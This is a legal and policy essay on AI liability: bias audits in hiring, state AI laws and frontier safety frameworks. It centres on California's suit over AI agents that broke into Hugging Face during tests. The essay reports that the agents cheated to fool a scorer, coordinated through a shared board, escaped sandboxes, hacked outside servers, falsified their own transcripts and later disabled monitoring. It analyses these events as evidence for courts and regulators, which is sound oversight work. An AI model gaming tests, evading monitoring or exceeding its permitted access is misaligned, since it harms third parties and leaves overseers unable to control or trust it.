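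The gap does not prove unlawful discrimination, because more of the men might have had a qualification the job requires. But suppose the software gives points for an unbroken work history, and the employer's own test shows that without this factor the software would advance 260 women and still advance 300 men, while predicting job performance equally well.

The employer has complete documents that identify women as a group at risk, report the ratio of 0.5 and the test, and record a senior manager's decision that the gap is within the company's tolerance. This could satisfy the NIST framework, which calls for evaluating and documenting bias. An auditor could also certify the employer under ISO/IEC 42001, since the employer followed its own criteria.

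Under Colorado's 2024 act, the employer might have claimed the presumption of reasonable care. The attorney general could have answered with the employer's own test. The employer was careless, by Hand's reasoning, to reject a nearly free change that would have given 110 more women an interview, and a program that tolerates that decision is hard to call reasonable. The find-and-cure defense would have failed because the employer cured nothing.

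If the employer had dropped the factor, it would have had a much better case. But the act did not define "cure," and correcting the software would help next year's applicants, not the 110 women who had already missed an interview.

Under Colorado's new act, each rejected woman will get an explanation and can request a human review. If 40 of the 850 request one and 20 succeed, the women's selection rate rises from 15% to 17%. Individual reviews are good at catching errors in one person's file, but no single applicant can see the pattern across all applicants. A discrimination suit is the better remedy, and the employer's documents would probably help the women's case more than the employer's.

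In Texas, the attorney general would probably lose even if the employer had no documents. The impact alone does not prove intent. The decision to keep the factor after seeing the test results is stronger evidence, but it may not be enough. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a discriminatory purpose under the Constitution means acting because of the effect on a group, not merely in spite of it. A Texas court might apply the same standard. The women could still sue under federal employment law, which allows claims based on disparate impact.

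They might even have trouble complaining to the state, because the Texas act provides an online complaint system for "consumers," a term that excludes people acting in an employment context.

### What New York City's bias audits produced

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to publish numbers like the 0.5 in this example. An employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer posts a summary. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though ordinary discrimination law still applies.

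For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers for the documents required by New York City's Local Law 144. They found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5%) and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment and lets employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Someone who can't find an audit therefore can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is violating the law.

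The published ratios may also be better than those of all the tools in use, since an employer with a bad ratio has more reason to decide that its tool is exempt.

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024). Auditors had trouble getting data from employers and software vendors, and people disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. The study concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime, partly because publishing a ratio does not stop an employer from using a biased tool.

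Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's consumer and worker protection department had received only two complaints in the law's first two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. State auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, so the result depended heavily on the reviewer, as it did with the payment card scanners.

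None of these studies measured whether hiring became fairer. They are good evidence that a documentation rule can fail to produce documents, but they don't show what would happen if the city set a pass mark or enforced the law properly.

### Tying protection to results

In *Standards for Software Liability* (2024), Jim Dempsey, who teaches cybersecurity law at Berkeley, proposed judging the product first and then the process used to develop it. A list of well-known dangerous features, such as default passwords and common coding errors, would set a minimum standard. A developer that shipped software with any of these features would be liable however good its paperwork was. Courts could also impose liability for other serious design defects. A safe harbor would protect developers that followed strong development practices from liability for flaws that are hard to detect, because even careful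 developers leave some of those.

Dempsey was writing about software security, but his division also works well for the hiring example. The minimum might forbid using a system with an impact ratio below 0.8 when the employer knows of a fairer version that is equally accurate. The employer in the example would break that rule, and its complete documentation would not be a defense.

Process evidence would be more useful for a small group of applicants. Suppose 12 applicants belong to one ethnic minority and the software advances only one. If their true selection rate were 30%, one or none would advance about 8.5% of the time, compared with about 44% of the time if it were 15%. The result is a reason for suspicion but far from proof, so it is fair to judge the employer's care by whether it noticed the result, pooled several years of data and checked again.

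A numerical rule could lead employers to adjust scores by race or sex to reach the required ratio, which federal law forbids for employment tests. It could also penalize an employer whose applicants actually differ in relevant qualifications. Requiring employers to explain a low ratio, and to switch to an equally good alternative when one is available, would avoid most of both problems. But employers would then have an incentive not to look for alternatives, so the law would also have to require them to look.

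The original version of California's SB 813 would have provided civil immunity for harms caused by an AI model or application if a private body designated by the attorney general had certified it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The law firm Pillsbury explained that these bodies would serve renewable three-year terms, audit developers' risk protocols and withdraw certification from noncompliant systems.

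An outside certifier's review is better than documents a company writes about itself, especially if the certifier tests the system. But immunity would have protected a developer even when the certifier was wrong, much like Washington's rule on payment card assessments. Lenient certifiers might also have attracted more business, as with the payment card scanners.

The bill changed a great deal before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026. A California State Assembly committee described a 2026 version with two sets of standards, one for meeting existing state law and a higher one for systems that went substantially beyond it. The signed law sets criteria for designating independent verification organizations, which can assess AI systems and models, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). In a California State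 Senate press release, the office of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, described the framework as voluntary. Coverage of the signing does not mention any immunity.

A companion law, AB 1405, requires the state to open a registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and bars unregistered auditors from conducting "covered" audits from then on. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), both laws define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. An auditor could apparently meet that definition by reviewing a company's procedures without testing how its AI performs.

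The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed both bills because California would be creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills. The trade group's concern is reasonable because auditors without a common test may reach different conclusions about the same system, as the New York reviewers did. But the registry's 2029 deadline leaves time to develop a common test. California could also publish how often each auditor fails a system, so outsiders could tell which auditors pass almost everyone.

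## Frontier AI safety frameworks and California's suit against OpenAI

The Colorado and Texas laws cover many ordinary businesses that use AI. Other state laws apply only to developers of the most capable ("frontier") models and require them to publish how they limit severe risks. In November 2026, California sued one of these developers, OpenAI, over a July test in which its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The court may have to decide what a safety process proves about a developer that lost control of its models.

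### What a frontier safety framework contains

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published account of how it assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. It usually has four parts:

- **Risk thresholds:** levels of dangerous capability, such as being able to carry out a serious cyberattack with little human help.
- **Evaluations:** tests of whether a model has reached a threshold.
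- **Safeguards:** the protections a model must have once it does, such as monitoring or filters that block dangerous requests.
- **Decision rules:** who decides whether to continue developing or to release the model, and on what evidence.

OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 edition covered biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model rated "High" in one of these areas needed adequate safeguards before release. A model rated "Critical" also needed them during development.

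Unlike NIST's AI framework, these documents attach consequences to a test result. But the developer sets the threshold, designs the test and judges whether its safeguards are adequate. Suppose one developer requires extra safeguards for any model that solves at least half of a set of hacking tasks, and another sets the threshold at 80%. A model that solves 65% would need the safeguards at the first company but not the second, and both companies would be following their frameworks.

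### Three state laws

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The laws differ on deadlines and audits.

| Law | In force from | Incident reports | Annual independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Within 15 days | No |
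| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Within 72 hours | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Required | From 2028 |

The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

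SB 53, as enacted in 2025, prohibits a large developer from breaking its own framework. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, a civil fine of up to $1 million. A developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, except for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The framework must cover the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight.

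The American Enterprise Institute considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. It also says transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. That is true, but a developer can limit its obligations by promising little. Ohio's safe harbor has the same weakness, since a company can lose its defense by missing a demanding deadline it set for itself.

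SB 53 does not make compliance a defense to a tort claim, and the institute does not list a safe harbor among the features common to all three laws. Unless a statute provides otherwise, courts would probably treat compliance as some evidence of due care, as they do with other safety statutes. Violating a framework could matter more than complying with it. A court might hesitate to call a violation negligence per se, because the company, not the legislature, wrote the standard. But a jury would still want to know why a developer ignored a precaution that it had publicly called necessary.

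### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its model GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype that it did not plan to release could exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents, which carry out tasks on their own, inside sandboxes meant to cut them off from the internet and from one another. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI said it had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full ability.

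Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared software service. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimated that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

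OpenAI wrote that the agents were looking online for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and were less interested in stealing answers. On either account, the attack grew out of cheating on a test. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway, although one declined after concluding that the activity was malicious, as a passage quoted below the LessWrong post *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* shows.

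The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's own timeline includes several earlier warnings:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| May 26 | Reached the internet through the shared service | An internal team noticed some forbidden internet access around this time |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the service and set off an alert | Traced the activity to the test and advised that it need not stop |
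| July 4–5 | Overloaded the service, which led to a second alert | Found the takeover, shut the service down and repaired it |
| July 7 | – | Resumed the cyber tests |
| July 8–13 | Got out through a different flaw and broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice the attack |
| July 19–20 | Attacked OpenAI's own systems and set off another alert | Connected the agents to the break-in and told Hugging Face |

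Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer.

SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report any of this. Loss of control of a model is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer is reportable only if the deception undermines the developer's controls, happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The agents' research into altering their own records might meet the first two conditions. The third is harder to judge, because under the act a catastrophic event is one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

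### What California alleges

Other states reacted first. In an August letter on behalf of 15 states, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) alleged that OpenAI had never confirmed that its isolated test environment was in fact isolated. The states also asked OpenAI to stop such tests until it could show that it could run them in a controlled way, according to the Iowa Attorney General's press release (2026).

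California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16 (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

The state brought two kinds of claim. One is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The other is for public nuisance, roughly a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the whole community shares, such as clean air or safe roads. Neither is a negligence claim, so the court need not ask directly whether OpenAI took due care. But most of the facts alleged would also matter in a negligence suit. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint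 for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI:

- tested models it knew to be dangerous after deliberately removing the safeguards it uses in its products;
- ran the tests in a flawed environment that the models could exploit;
- failed to supervise the tests properly, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped;
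- broke its own internal policies;
- misled customers and the public by describing its monitoring as robust and its sandboxes as strong enough to hold the models.

The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas with public information and heavily redacted documents. No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

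The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing what counts as losing control and how many tests OpenAI ran. Wijk and colleagues reported that the July evaluation alone launched tens of thousands of agents. Eighty incidents in a million runs would be one in 12,500, but a single incident can involve hundreds of agents and do serious damage. The count also includes only incidents that OpenAI detected, so a developer with poor monitoring might report fewer, as with hospital breaches.

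Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, reported that the state wants an injunction, restitution, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant. If it counted a million customers who saw a misleading safety promise, the penalty would be $2.5 billion. The deception claims could therefore lead to far larger penalties than the claims about the tests. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reported that Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he calls risky.

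### Whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack

The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable," arguing that OpenAI knew its models were skilled at hacking and sometimes broke rules to complete tasks, but still tested them in a weak sandbox. OpenAI's timeline supports a more specific version of this argument. Before the tests resumed on July 7, staff had seen agents reach the internet and had found that agents had taken over an internal service.

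OpenAI has a reasonable answer to part of this. Its staff repaired the service before resuming, and the agents then escaped through a different, previously unknown flaw. OpenAI attributed the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. It also wrote that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

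That last point may not help much in court. Judges generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, and the responders in June had already linked the improvised message board to the test. Also, if agents have just broken out of a sandbox through one unknown flaw, a careful company should assume they may find another, and it doesn't need to predict which one.

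A court would still have to separate what staff knew at the time from what investigators learned later. In May, for example, agents used login tokens that other people had exposed online to create material on Hugging Face, which looks very similar to what happened in July. The state's case is considerably stronger if OpenAI knew this before July 7. If OpenAI discovered it only in August, it is evidence of poor monitoring but not evidence that the company ignored a warning.

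The June 27 alert resembles the risk score of 790 in the Patco case, which nobody at the bank reviewed. OpenAI did somewhat better, because its staff investigated the alert and made a decision. The record of why they let the test continue could therefore be among the most important documents in California's suit.

### A precaution OpenAI already had

OpenAI's report also describes a precaution that would probably have worked. Its models write out much of their reasoning as they go, and a second model can read it and warn staff about signs of cheating or hacking. Before the incident, OpenAI used this monitoring mainly on internal coding agents and much less on research tests. OpenAI concluded that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

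Hand's formula applies here even without an estimate of how likely a break-in was. If monitoring a round of tests costs $100,000 and a break-in would do $20 million of damage, mostly to other people, then the monitor is worth buying when it reduces the chance of a break-in by more than half a percentage point. Agents had already taken over an internal service in June, so a reduction of that size seems easy to achieve.

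The comparison is slightly unfair because OpenAI revised the monitor after the attack, when it knew what to look for. California's evidence code also generally prevents a claimant from using later precautions to prove earlier fault. But the state could point out that OpenAI was already monitoring its coding agents in July, which suggests it could have monitored the tests too.

The report also describes preliminary experiments in which agents that ran with the instructions and controls from OpenAI's coding product attacked outside systems less than 1% as often as agents in the research setup. This supports one part of OpenAI's defense, since it is good evidence that customers were much safer than the July tests might suggest, but it weakens another part because it is also evidence that OpenAI removed effective protections from its most dangerous tests. The company had a sound reason to remove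 the filters, since testers can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. But without the filters, safety depended almost entirely on the sandbox and the people watching it.

### "Every major AI lab"

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri objected that the suit singles out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with the attorney general.

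Some evidence supports the first point. In August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company after a misconfiguration during tests by an outside firm, according to an Associated Press story on SHOOTonline. Anthropic had also described models that went beyond their instructions, got online and found ways around other companies' security.

Legally, this is an appeal to custom, like the one Hand rejected in *The T.J. Hooper*. It may help the state, since a risk that every lab has identified is easier to foresee. But those disclosures came after the attack, so they don't show what OpenAI should have known in early July. To judge OpenAI's care, a court would need to know how other developers isolated and monitored similar tests at the time, and companies rarely publish such details.

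Boone reports that Bonta also cites later events, including OpenAI's October disclosure that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring. The disclosure can't show that the July attack was foreseeable, but it is relevant to whether the danger continues and whether the court should order changes.

### What the Preparedness Framework could prove

OpenAI could use its framework to show that it had thought about cyber risk in advance, assigned people to manage it and tested its models before release. The July tests were the sort of evaluation a safety framework requires. A developer that never measured its models' hacking ability would have avoided this incident, but it would have been less careful. This is probably OpenAI's best argument based on process, although it justifies only the decision to run the tests, not how OpenAI ran them.

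California could use the same document to show that OpenAI understood the danger. A company that publishes a threshold for models that can carry out cyberattacks can hardly call a cyberattack by such a model unimaginable. The state can also compare the framework's public statements with internal records, as the SEC did with SolarWinds' claims. The alleged breaches of internal policies matter because it is hard for a company to argue that a precaution was unnecessary when its own policy required it, as UnitedHealth's did with multi-factor login.

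A breach of the framework might also support the state's claim directly. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a court can treat a violation of another statute as an unlawful business practice, and a large developer violates SB 53 if it breaches its own framework.

Whether OpenAI broke the framework may depend on how it had rated the prototype. Under the 2025 edition, a "Critical" model needed safeguards during development, so a leaky sandbox would be strong evidence of a violation. A "High" model did not need its main safeguards until release, and OpenAI did not plan to release this one. If the same rules applied in July 2026 and the prototype was rated "High," OpenAI might have complied with them even though 700 of its agents attacked another company.

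Neither side could use the framework to show that the sandbox was secure, because a framework describes a company's plans, not the results of testing its systems. If every large developer publishes a framework because the law requires it, having one also does not help a court distinguish careful developers from careless ones (a likelihood ratio of 1). A court would learn more from records of the framework in use, such as a record that staff postponed a test because the sandbox was not ready.

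Such records are unusual in that the agents can falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had worked out how to make one command look like another in their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained some falsified passages. All the falsification they saw was small in scale and meant to fool the scorer, not a court. Still, the transcripts are written by the agents whose conduct they record, a problem a bank doesn't have with its server logs. A developer that relies on transcripts to show what happened may need a second set of records that its models cannot access.

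### Cheating rates in Gray Swan's tests

Outsiders can measure the kind of cheating that led to the Hugging Face attack. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which records how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
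| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

One of the two Google models cheated almost eight times as often as the other. This is unlikely to be chance, because even if each scenario counted only once, the difference would be about 2 in 25 against 16 in 25. One might conclude that a company's safety process is a poor guide to how a particular model behaves.

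That conclusion is tentative because Google's framework may never have applied to this behavior. Frontier frameworks mainly address catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons and large cyberattacks, so a developer can follow one faithfully without measuring how often its models cheat on ordinary tasks. Flash models are also Google's smaller and cheaper line, so this one may have fallen below the thresholds that require extra safeguards. It is also from an earlier generation, and Google may have improved its training since.

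The gap shows that a buyer can't infer a low cheating rate just because a developer has a framework. It isn't evidence that Google broke its framework or that the framework failed at its purpose. A fairer test of the frameworks would compare two models that both exceeded the same threshold, on a behavior the framework specifically covers.

If frameworks leave out cheating, that may be a mistake. The agents in July were trying to pass a test, and their attempts to fool the scorer grew into a cyberattack on another company. A developer that tested only its models' ability to hack would have missed much of the reason they carried out the attack.

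OpenAI's low rate also shows the limits of outcome evidence, because its model cheated least and yet its agents attacked Hugging Face. Gray Swan tested a released model, whereas the prototype behind most of the July attack was never meant for release and ran without the usual protections. Even if only 0.8% of agents cheat, a developer that launches 20,000 of them has 160 cheating agents, which is enough for an attack if they can find one another.

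No published study appears to have compared ratings of developers' frameworks with the measured behavior of their models. Such a study would have very few companies to compare. Four developers can be ranked in only 24 ways, so even a perfect match between framework quality and good behavior would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The ranking would also depend on which models were chosen, since Google is third of the four with Gemini 4 Neon and last with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Researchers might learn more by following one developer's models over several years and checking whether their behavior changed after a specific change to its framework.

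### Outside evaluators and their right to publish

Developers have begun to let outsiders check some of this from inside the company. METR's investigation was an early example, and its terms show how much such checks depend on the developer. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand transcripts, which were so long that they left much of the analysis to AI agents they acknowledged were often unreliable. OpenAI set the scope and could redact any non-public information. Wijk and colleagues stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where their report noted it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their experiments.

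The investigation's scope largely excluded the question of due care. OpenAI left out the earlier incidents during training, its response to the attack and its plans to prevent another. The investigators could therefore establish what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had supervised them properly. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the full account of events before and after the attack comes from OpenAI's report. The investigators did not see that report before publication or check its claims.

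They also disclosed a conflict of interest. They knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and they acknowledged that this had influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. An evaluator can lose access this way even if it takes no fee. Payment card scanners face a cruder version of the same problem, since merchants can switch to a more lenient firm.

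A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* wanted AI investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that federal plane crash investigators have, imposed by law if necessary. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a thorough investigation would require the ability to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents.

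Two developers have since made longer-term arrangements with outside evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that six METR staff members would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named four organizations that will work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has an agreed scope and can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

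The comparison with bank examiners is a little generous, because a bank can't choose its examiners or end their access. Still, these arrangements should produce better evidence than a framework can. An evaluator present in June could have recorded the alert and the decision to continue before anyone knew how the test would end. A court would have good reason to trust that record if the developer could not redact the relevant parts.

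OpenAI also disclosed more after the attack than breached companies usually do. It hired outside lawyers, who were assisted by technical experts including the security firm CrowdStrike. This is the usual arrangement for keeping an investigation privileged. But OpenAI also published a 37-page report that includes the unflattering decision of June 27, and that report now provides some of the best support for the state's case. Other developers may conclude that such candor increases their legal risk, but the state also alleges that OpenAI withheld information, which suggests that silence is risky too.

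### Federal proposals

Congress has not set a duty of care for AI developers, but several members want to. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized a Reuters report on talks between Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Their draft would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators had not published a text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

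Much would depend on the word "goal." Ohio's act only requires a company to design its security program for certain purposes, so a program can qualify even if it fails to achieve them. If Congress defined the duty of care the same way, a developer might satisfy it with a well-written framework. If Congress instead required reasonable precautions, a court could ask whether the developer should have stopped the test in June.

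By early December there were three more detailed proposals, which Transformer compared in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None has become law, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Sponsor | Main provision |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | A federal regulator that could block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Government approval before the release of an advanced model |
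| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |

Other members of Congress have focused on liability. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that a bipartisan group of senators has called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, arguing that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

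The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act would change the role of process evidence most. If it makes developers pay for their models' unintended actions without proof of carelessness, Hugging Face could recover its losses without anyone examining the June 27 decision. Following a framework would then be no defense, although a developer would still have a financial reason to follow one that worked. Under a duty of care, Hugging Face would instead have to show that OpenAI should have acted differently, and the framework, the alerts and the staff's reasons for continuing would all be evidence.
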